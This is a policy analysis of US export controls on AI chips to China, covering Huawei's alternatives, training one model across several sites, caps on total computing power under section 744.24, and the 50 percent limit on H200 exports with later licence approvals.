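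Huawei's engineers also tested how well the machine runs DeepSeek-R1. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with an average of 1,850 for each H800 in DeepSeek's own service. However, Huawei was testing its own product, and the two figures come from different conditions. IFP cites reports that the Ascend 910C has only about 60 percent of the H100's performance at inference. Huawei's result also depends on how long users are willing to wait. At up to 50 milliseconds per token, the chips could serve many users at once, but when the engineers required less than 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second. A company with weaker chips may therefore handle ordinary chat well but need far more chips for uses where speed is important.

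The Ascend 910C is well above the US threshold, so CloudMatrix doesn't quite test whether chips below it can replace stronger ones. Each 910C contributes about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second to the machine's speed, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, more than two and a half times the threshold of 4,800. A buyer limited to chips just below 4,800 TPP would need at least 600 to match Nvidia's 72, and a buyer using H20s would need about 1,200. Huawei has shown that it is manageable to use five chips in place of each Nvidia chip, but using 17 H20s in place of each would require a much bigger network, and nobody has shown that a network that size would work as well.

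Whether the extra power matters depends on the country. Patel and colleagues argue that it is no great obstacle in China, which has added as much generating capacity since about 2011 as the entire US grid has. China lacks advanced chips, however, and making up for weaker chips by using more of them uses more of what is scarce, as well as more high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues write that most Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained TSMC silicon that Huawei had obtained by getting around US sanctions. So a Chinese company can replace strong chips with weak ones most easily if it can import the weak ones, as it could with the H20. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

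### Training one model across several sites

A buyer with enough weak chips still needs somewhere to house them. In October 2024 the largest training clusters had about 100,000 chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) claimed that China already had enough chips, imported and domestic, to build the world's largest cluster. But the chips were scattered, and the largest known Chinese clusters were a third of the size of the largest American ones. If a developer can train one model across several sites, it doesn't need to bring the chips together.

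Training one model across many sites seems feasible for a rich company with its own cables. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that a single company trained this way. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would combine their results about every five seconds, and would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to avoid slowing the training by more than 5 percent.

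The difficulty in connecting the sites is the quantity of data they must exchange, not the distance between them. The enormous model that Epoch AI imagines would require 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Light in an optical fibre would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the whole 4,800 kilometres of cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, but it expects companies to prefer a single large site as long as they can get enough power there, because one site is simpler to run.

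The Google researchers behind the failure simulations have a method that needs much less data. It is called Decoupled DiLoCo, where DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

1. Each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data.
2. The researchers divide the model's weights into 24 fragments. At each training step, the groups send one fragment to a central server, so every fragment gets its turn once in 24 steps.
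3. The server waits briefly for the groups to report, then combines the fragments it has received. A group that has processed more text has more influence on the result.
4. The server sends the combined fragment back, and the groups continue training, which they never stopped doing in the meantime.
5. If a group fails, the server carries on without it. When the group returns, it copies the latest version of the model from another group.

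*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that conventional training across eight data centres would need a connection of 198 gigabits per second, while its new method would need 0.84. These figures are from a simulation, but Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over real connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation over the same distance. Models trained with the new method did about as well on standard tests as those trained in the usual way. The models were small, and the paper's direct comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters.

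The method also makes it easier to combine different chips. Google trained a small model on two generations of its own chips. The slowest groups of chips were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added further random variation in speed. When the server waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With the new method this rose to 100 percent, and the test results were about the same. The gap between an H20 and a B200 is far larger than 18 percent. In principle a developer could make up for that larger gap by putting more chips in the slower groups, but each group would still need enough fast local connections to train a whole copy of the model.

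Training over the ordinary internet is harder and less advanced. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model, trained by a network that anyone with suitable hardware could join, was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. This was a big advance on earlier attempts. But in December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest finished models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models. The network then training Covenant-72B had about one three-hundredth of the effective speed of a leading AI data centre. Epoch AI expected such projects to keep growing quickly but not to catch up before 2030, mainly because they would struggle to get enough chips.

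Splitting the work among groups of chips also wastes some computing power. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight with the original DiLoCo method is like losing a third of the computing power, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the loss continues to grow at that rate, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much. That estimate extrapolates far beyond eight groups, and the newer methods may do better or worse.

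To comply with the supercomputer restriction, Chinese companies would have needed almost 500 data centres. IFP thought they were unlikely to build that many, because large sites are so much more efficient. By the same extrapolation, a developer training across 500 sites would need about 3.4 times as much computation as at a single site. That is a large penalty, but smaller than the penalty for training on H20s in the first place. A developer could also train any one model at far fewer than 500 sites, which would require less extra computation.

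It is less clear whether Chinese companies could train a model partly at home and partly on rented chips abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that they could use overseas chips for large-scale training, because of the communication delay. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that delay alone would not prevent it, and Google's method tolerates much longer delays. If the developer rents all the chips at one foreign site, the distance to China hardly matters, because the chips only have to communicate with each other. A limit on computing power per site would do little to stop a developer that can link several sites, unless it also applied to their combined power.

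## Caps on total computing power

Under an aggregate cap, a buyer cannot increase its allowance by replacing strong chips with weaker ones. BIS also does not have to amend the cap when new chips come out. If Nvidia releases a chip with twice the TPP, the cap allows half as many. But someone has to keep a running total, and chip data sheets do not contain the information needed to do that.

BIS has tried two kinds of cap. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how much computing power countries and companies could receive. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which took effect in November 2026, limits how much computing power a data centre can provide without a licence to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

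### What the AI Diffusion Rule limited

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. A small group of close allies could import AI chips fairly freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. Most of the world was in a middle tier, where each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 49,900 H100s.

A small customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to National Law Review. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Large data-centre operators could apply for validated status, which came with larger allowances. In return, they would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The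 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the exceptions and the validation programme as ways to ease exports to destinations that raised no security concerns.

An operator with permission to build in many countries also had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An operator with a total of 1 billion TPP could place 250 million outside that group, but only 70 million, or about 4,400 H100s, in any one of those countries, so it would need at least four of them to use the full amount. Because the limits were percentages, the operator could place more computing power in those countries if it built more at home.

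### Who had to do the adding

Exporters had a fairly simple task. They added up the TPP of the chips in each item they wanted to export, and filed a separate application for each country that had an allocation. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed these instructions in August 2026. Because every exporter's applications went to BIS, it could keep a running total for each country, which no exporter could have done alone.

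The annual allowance for small customers was harder to check, since a customer might buy from several sellers that knew nothing of each other's sales. A buyer could also have gotten around it by ordering through several companies. Thirty customers that each took the full 26.9 million would together receive 807 million TPP in a year, more than the country's entire allocation, and officials would have had to find out whether they were thirty separate companies. Only the operator knew what it had installed around the world, so to check the 75 and 7 percent limits, BIS would have had to trust the operator's figures or inspect its sites.

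Morrison Foerster recounts that BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. A middle-tier country might have objected because a single cluster of 100,000 H100s, as large as the biggest in October 2024, would have required twice its national allocation. The owner would have needed validated status to build it, even if the country had good relations with Washington. Companies also had little time to influence the details, because the comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the day most of the obligations were due to begin.

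The November 2026 rule made the repeal formal. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS removed the country tiers, the small-customer exception, validated status for data centres and the control on model weights. It kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips, an authority the new cap depends on.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and companies whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters there. (For short, they are called "restricted companies" below, though most of the concern is about Chinese ones.)

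The requirement does not cover high-bandwidth memory that a company sells separately. It applies in every foreign country, including allies. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding certainty. No licence exceptions apply, but BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

National Law Review estimated how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold.

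| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s would fit in 95 ordinary servers. A company that rents three full racks of the newest equipment stays under the threshold, at about 11.7 million TPP, but a fourth rack puts it well over.

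These are small installations. At the 2,700 watts per chip estimated earlier, 334 B200s use only 0.9 megawatts. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre using all its power for B200s would have about 3,700 of them, or 11 times the new threshold.

A developer limited to 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 757 H100s, could not compete with the largest training runs. At peak speed, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. But if IFP's calculation for Tencent is right, they could have trained the company's Hunyuan-Large model in a little over two months. The cap therefore allows a restricted company to train a fairly large model without anyone applying for a licence.

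### When the chips are already there

BIS treats a change from a permitted use of chips to a prohibited one as an "in-country transfer" that needs a licence. It does so because, if the limit applied only when chips cross a border, an operator could easily avoid it by importing chips for local customers and finding Chinese customers later.

Suppose an operator in Japan lawfully imports 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company without moving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the operator needs a licence for the new arrangement, and would need one even if another company had imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn the recipient about this requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant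 Computing Power* (2026) concludes that licences now depend partly on the services a company provides with its hardware.

The licence requirement can also cover chips that the Chinese customer does not use, because it applies to controlled chips destined for a data centre that exceeds the threshold. On that wording, the Japanese operator would need a licence for its next shipment even if every new chip were for a Japanese university. This gives operators a strong reason to keep restricted companies below the threshold or refuse them as customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving those companies from separate facilities.

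Data centres in the United States are outside the cap because, as National Law Review points out, a chip installed there has not been exported, and an in-country transfer by definition happens in a foreign country. The text therefore lets a Chinese company rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia but may require a licence for 758 in Malaysia. One possible justification is that American authorities can investigate a domestic data centre more easily. But if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, the chips' location should not matter much.

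### A share or an amount

BIS also relies on an older control, section 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has required a licence to export chips "for an entity" that is from China or another restricted place. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS interprets this to include exports on behalf of a restricted company that remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power.

The two tests cover different arrangements. A data centre with 400 H100s has 6.3 million TPP, so a Chinese company could use all of it without exceeding the new threshold. If the company uses 60 percent of it, though, the older control may apply. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company that uses 40 percent is below the older control's 50 percent threshold, but its 4,000 chips have about 63 million TPP, more than five times the new threshold.

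A percentage cap is easier for an operator to follow, but it allows more computing power as the data centre gets bigger. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If an operator with 10,000 H100s had measured its business in chips, it could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, about six and a half times what section 744.24 allows without a licence.

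### Knowing the customer's customers

To comply with section 744.24, a company selling chips to a data centre has to know who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to produce it on request. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, because otherwise a restricted company could rent computing power through a subsidiary or a spun-off business. Holland & Knight interprets the language on control as covering more than formal ownership.

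BIS also counts computing power that a data centre provides to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to it. For example, a Singaporean firm might rent chips in its own name to train models for a Chinese client. The data centre's operator couldn't tell this from the customer's name or bill, so it would have to ask what the work was for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information.

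Supplying models also raises a measurement problem. Suppose the Singaporean firm uses 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot, and Chinese companies account for 5 percent of its use. If the firm counts only their share of the work, it gets about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold. If it counts every chip that helps to serve them, it gets 31.7 million, well above the threshold. Aggregate TPP is defined as the sum of the TPP of the chips in a group, which doesn't help much in deciding which chips belong in the group.

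### Separate customers and linked data centres

The same difficulty arises when an operator has several restricted customers. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, their combined access is 15.8 million TPP, but each has only about 1.6 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add these together. Katten describes the threshold as applying to access by "a" restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group, while other firms' summaries use the plural "companies".

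If the cap covers all of an operator's restricted customers together, it limits each data centre's total business with China, and a start-up could find that others had already used up the allowance. If it applies to each corporate group separately, a data centre could serve any number of Chinese companies with 757 H100s each, and BIS would have to watch for groups that only pretend to be separate. A separate cap for each group better matches a concern about who can train a powerful model, but a combined cap is harder to get around.

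BIS dealt more directly with chips being divided among sites. The threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition needs to include digital links because a developer can train one model across distant sites with fairly modest connections, as Google's tests showed.

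But almost all data centres have some connection to each other, and a cloud company may copy data between its sites just for backup. The definition seems to require more than a connection, since the sites must operate together as a whole. An operator that wanted to keep its sites separate could stop balancing work between them, though it would then use its chips less efficiently. BIS would need to look at the operator's software to check that the sites were really separate, because the cables might be the same either way.

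It is less clear whether sites count as linked when the customer connects them. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators and connect them with its own software. The total would be about 33 million TPP, but each operator would see only 11 million. If those sites count as linked, the operators would need licences for something they could discover only by asking the customer or comparing records with competitors. If they don't, the cap applies to each operator separately, and a company could rent 757 H100s from each of 100 operators, 75,700 in total, without any licence. Managing 100 contracts and slow connections would be inconvenient, but the arrangement might be quite practical for running models, because the groups of chips don't need to communicate.

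### Capacity that changes from day to day

The threshold applies to the amount of computing power a customer can access, regardless of how long the access lasts. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, with 15.8 million TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it, with 11.1 million TPP, despite being able to do 36 times as much calculation.

A limit on chip-hours or total operations would treat these customers more sensibly, but a seller deciding whether to ship would have to predict how long each customer would stay. Under the present threshold, an operator can set its cloud software in advance to refuse a customer more than a certain number of chips at once, which is much easier than explaining high usage afterwards.

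Flexible contracts make a customer's computing power harder to count. A customer that has reserved 500 H100s, with the right to use 400 more when others leave them idle, could have access to 7.9 million TPP on one day and 14.2 million on the next. Because the test includes computing power that a data centre "will provide", a cautious exporter would probably count the maximum in the contract. An operator that counted average use might reach a different answer for the same chips and customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document their method, which is sensible while the correct one is still uncertain.

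### The choice of numerical precision

BIS calculates a chip's TPP at whichever bit length gives the highest figure, so the number of chips that the cap allows depends on numerical precision. If the B300 is faster than the B200 only at 4 bits, it has 36,000 TPP at 8 bits. 300 B300s would then have 10.8 million TPP at 8 bits, which is under the threshold, but they have 16.2 million by BIS's method, which is over it.

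For a customer that trains with 8-bit numbers, the cap is then a third stricter on B300s than on B200s. A customer that can use 4-bit numbers benefits from the extra speed, so counting it makes sense. BIS could avoid the difference by calculating the total at one fixed bit length, but chipmakers could then focus on improving speed at other bit lengths. The choice of bit length matters more for a cap than for a per-chip threshold. All of these chips are far above 4,800 TPP at any reasonable precision, but under a cap, any change in a chip's TPP changes how many chips are allowed.

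Like TPP, the cap ignores memory, so a customer can have just as many H200s as H100s.

### The 90-day deadline and the recommender exception

BIS gives a data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, it faces "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Whether an operator can meet the deadline therefore depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

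The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP would qualify. An operator just below that figure can't be certain that its volume doesn't qualify, though the threshold would make little sense if BIS regarded smaller amounts as significant.

"Commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content on sites such as online shops and social media, are exempt. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, and systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify. The supplier must also report to BIS the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out. The exemption could spare the video business of a company like ByteDance from the cap while still restricting its language models.

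The exception requires an operator to know what its customer is running, which limits on hardware were supposed to make unnecessary. Katten also found a contradiction. The regulation excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but under the introduction, operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

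### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover rented computing capacity. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore lawfully give remote access to customers in places where they could not have sent the chips. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it.

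The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, had argued that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed the new power.

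BIS answers that it is regulating chips, as it always has. Export controls have long depended on a product's end use as well as its destination, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", in a passage The Vanguard USA quotes. This argument seems strongest for new shipments. A seller that knows its chips will serve a Chinese company is in much the same position as one that knows its machine tools will go to a weapons factory, and the government can require a licence for both.

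BIS's legal authority seems weaker when an operator already owns the chips and only changes customers, because BIS has to call the change a transfer although the equipment stays in the same building with the same owner. Its authority for the 90-day requirement is weaker still, because the requirement applies to services that operators were already providing. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the required licences would lift. A court could accept the control on shipments and still reject part of the control on services. An earlier request for legislation wouldn't settle the matter, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

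BIS's reading of the 2023 control is also controversial because it applies to past conduct. BIS writes that the control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips, and advises anyone who violated it to come forward. National Law Review calls this surprising after years in which companies openly built data centres for Chinese tenants, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. Those statements are partly compatible with the older advice, because that advice covered selling a computing service, while the 2023 control covers exporting a chip on someone's behalf. But a company reading the advice and the control in 2024 could easily have concluded that renting was allowed.

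### Objections to the cap

Lawyers who advise data centres and their suppliers object most often to the work and uncertainty involved. Operators have to investigate owners and downstream users, rewrite contracts and choose a method of counting, and the supplier faces a legal presumption against it if the answers are inadequate. BIS replies that without these checks, companies could evade the control by restructuring. Operators already measure what their customers use in order to bill them, so their records should show how many chips a customer had, but not necessarily who owns the customer or whom it is working for.

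WilmerHale describes the threshold as notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let a customer receive more than twice as much (26.9 million TPP) without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because that allowance was for ordinary customers in countries not under an embargo. Section 744.24 concerns companies that normally couldn't buy even one H100, so letting them rent 757 is a concession. A better objection is that a threshold of 95 servers covers many companies of no strategic importance. BIS could approve those case by case, but an operator with a choice of customers may prefer not to wait.

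There may also be a commercial cost, because a foreign operator might buy fewer American chips if they came with restrictions on its future customers. It might not be able to buy anything comparable, though, since advanced chips are scarce in China itself. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote American technology around the world while keeping sensitive uses under control. US agencies seem to have disagreed on the question. WilmerHale infers this from the press release, which attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

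### Joining a cap to a per-chip threshold

Section 744.24 already combines a limit on total computing power with a per-chip test, because it counts only chips that 3A090 covers. The H20 was outside 3A090, so a data centre could provide 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company, about 24 million TPP in total, and none would count. BIS could fix this by setting a lower performance threshold for counting than for licensing. Exporters could still sell a chip between the two thresholds without a licence, but a data centre would have to include it in its total. The counting threshold would need to be high enough to exclude gaming cards.

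A more ambitious design would combine a moving per-chip threshold with a cap on China's total computing power. The threshold might track the best chips that Chinese companies could make in quantity, so that imports were never much better than domestic chips. The cap would stop China from making up for weaker chips by importing more of them. Without the threshold, China could fill the whole cap with the most efficient chips.

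The national total would be hard to work with, however, because it includes chips that China makes itself. Suppose the cap were equal to 1 million H100s, and analysts estimated China's domestic supply at between 700,000 and 900,000. BIS could then allow imports of 100,000 to 300,000. An uncertainty of one-eighth either way in domestic supply would make a threefold difference in how much American companies could sell. If domestic supply passed 1 million, the import allowance would fall to zero, and the cap could not limit China's total any further.

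BIS would also have to decide whether to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and section 744.24 does not provide a total for those. BIS could add up the applications it received for each country under the Diffusion Rule, but under the new rule most of the information stays in thousands of separate contracts and customer files, which exporters must be able to produce if BIS asks. A data centre below the threshold needs no licence under section 744.24, so BIS may never learn how much computing power it provides.

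## Caps on the number of chips

A cap on the number of chips avoids the arguments about bit length, because the seller only has to count units and stop at the limit. Among recent US rules, the January 2026 rule on sales to China comes closest to such a cap. People usually describe its best-known condition as limiting China to half as many of a given chip as the United States receives, but the regulation expresses that limit in TPP.

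### How the 50 percent limit works

An exporter that wants case-by-case review for an H200-class chip has to show that the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The regulation sets this limit in TPP, although BIS's introduction to the rule refers simply to shipments of the product.

For a single chip model, a limit measured in TPP works as a cap on the number of chips, because every chip of that model has the same TPP. If US customers have received 1 million H200s, they have received 15.8 billion TPP. Half of that is 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s.

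If one application covered two models, the export allowance could depend on whether they were counted separately or together. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips of 20,000 TPP and 100,000 chips of 10,000 TPP in the United States. If the models were counted separately, it could export 50,000 of each. If they were counted together, its allowance would be 1.5 billion TPP, enough for 75,000 of the stronger chips. The regulation compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which supports counting each model separately. McGuire reads it the same way in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

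The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. The allowance therefore doesn't renew each year, and an exporter could ship the whole amount at once. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that this weakens BIS's leverage, because a customer that can buy hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not care much about a threat to stop future sales.

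The applicant certifies the figures, giving BIS the number of units shipped to US commercial customers and evidence that it is within the limit. BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely. The US figure is harder to check because it excludes chips that an American company bought for a data centre abroad, and a chipmaker may not know where all its customers installed their chips.

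Exports to China are easier to count because customs officers can count the chips when they enter the United States. The chips pass through the country for a laboratory test, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains.

The limit is also not absolute. An application without the certification faces a presumption of denial rather than a ban, and CNAS notes that the administration can change the rule at any time and approve exports above the limit.

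### How many chips the limit allows

Nvidia does not publish its US sales of H200s. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from an estimate by Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. CNAS uses the same sales data but a higher US share.

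| Estimate | H200s sold worldwide | H200s sold for use in the US | Limit for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 2.1 million | about 1.6 million | 787,500 |
| CNAS | 2 million | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
| McGuire | not given | about 2 million | about 1 million |

IFP adds about 29,600 of AMD's MI325X chips. It puts the maximum for both models at about 1 million because actual US sales might be higher than these estimates.

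IAPS expected the limit to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, as US customers bought more. This seems too high, since US customers would have to buy another 300,000 chips every quarter. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's combined worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s sold to US customers, the limit would have risen by only 11,500.

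Each product has its own cap, so the total depends on how many products qualify. The H100 is also below the rule's technical limits, and McGuire estimates that it could add another million chips. CNAS calculates that China could import the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government approved every newly eligible model, though CNAS expected approvals only for the two that the tariff covers, the H200 and the MI325X.

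The same formula would allow far more computing power if BIS applied it to newer chips. McGuire calculates that half of US sales of the GB300 could be 2.5 million units. If each unit is one B300, their combined computing power is 135 billion TPP. That is about 8.5 times the computing power of a million H200s, from 2.5 times as many chips.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

President Trump argued that selling H200s would keep American companies ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that he also said the policy would help American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled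 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

In the rule, BIS gives a reason more closely connected to the limit. It wanted the conditions to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A limit of one half guarantees an American lead in H200s, but the total lead also depends on newer American chips, which China can't buy, and on the chips China makes itself. CNAS accepts that the American lead will grow if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed, but it still considers the exports harmful.

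The commercial argument depends on how China responds. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese government had made some imports conditional on buying domestic chips in a "70:30" ratio. If so, H200 imports would add to demand for Chinese chips rather than reduce it. The gain for taxpayers also seems small. IAPS estimates that the 25 percent charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, about 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue.

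McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because BIS acknowledges that the exports are dangerous and then provides a way to approve them. He thinks BIS would block most sales if it applied the conditions strictly, and would do little about the danger if it applied them loosely. A million H200s could fill the largest AI data centre in the world, and by his estimate would increase the computing power that China installs in 2026 by 250 percent. He also doubts that the Commerce Department could prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false certification. A smaller limit would address some of these objections, but McGuire would rather ban AI chip exports to China altogether.

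Another of the rule's conditions concerns American supply. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers. IFP finds only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would do so, but strong evidence that making new ones would. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 contains eight of the same type. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s:

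100,000 × 6 / 8 = 75,000

Those B200s would have 2.7 billion TPP, compared with 1.58 billion for the H200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is the maximum loss, because IFP assumes that the supply of memory can't increase. The number of chips is a better guide than TPP to the effect on factories, because a B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200 but needs only a third more memory.

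### What BIS approved, and what Nvidia shipped

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* identifies the approved chips as H200s and MI325Xs. Neither article gives a total for each model, but Mathur lists some of the largest approvals.

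| Customer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |

These add up to about 250,000 Nvidia chips and 225,000 AMD chips, which leaves about 405,000 of the 879,868 unaccounted for. The full 879,868 would have about 15.1 billion TPP if the remaining chips were all H200s, or 17.1 billion if they were all MI325Xs. BIS therefore approved the equivalent of 950,000 to 1.08 million H100s, if Outlook India is right about the models.

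The figure of 75,000 appears six times in the table. This suggests that BIS allowed each customer up to 75,000 chips from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such limit. If BIS did cap the number of chips this way, it allowed AMD's customers more computing power, because 75,000 MI325Xs have about a third more TPP than 75,000 H200s. The cap would also have let ByteDance and Tencent double their allowances by ordering from both suppliers.

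The AMD approvals are hard to reconcile with the 50 percent limit. To export 225,000 MI325Xs, AMD would need to have shipped 450,000 to US customers. IFP cites an Epoch AI estimate that AMD had sold only about 79,200 worldwide by late 2025. Perhaps AMD sold far more than Epoch AI estimated, or some of the chips were another model. BIS may also have approved the orders on the understanding that AMD would stop at the limit, which applies to chips exported, not chips approved. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

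The Nvidia approvals fit more easily within the limit. Subtracting the 225,000 AMD chips leaves at most about 655,000 approved Nvidia chips, which is below even IFP's estimate of the limit.

Far fewer chips reached China. Shepardson and Freifeld report for Reuters that BIS had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May 2026, but that none had received any. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few". Mathur reports that the data list the orders in the table as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

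BIS was partly responsible for the delay. According to Tom's Hardware, the agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and slow processing seems to have held up Nvidia's sales for months. The Chinese government also held them up. IFP writes that Nvidia paused H200 production in early March while waiting for China to approve the imports. CNAS mentions reports that Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country. So for most of 2026 the 50 percent limit probably had little effect on how many chips China received.

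A cap on the number of chips also doesn't restrict who buys them. Outlook India reports approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies linked to China's military. Together they account for about 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total.

### What counts as one chip

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to ship 5,000 to 10,000 "chip modules" to China, equivalent to 40,000 to 80,000 H200s. Each module therefore held eight chips. A cap of 10,000 units would allow eight times as many chips if it counted modules instead of individual chips.

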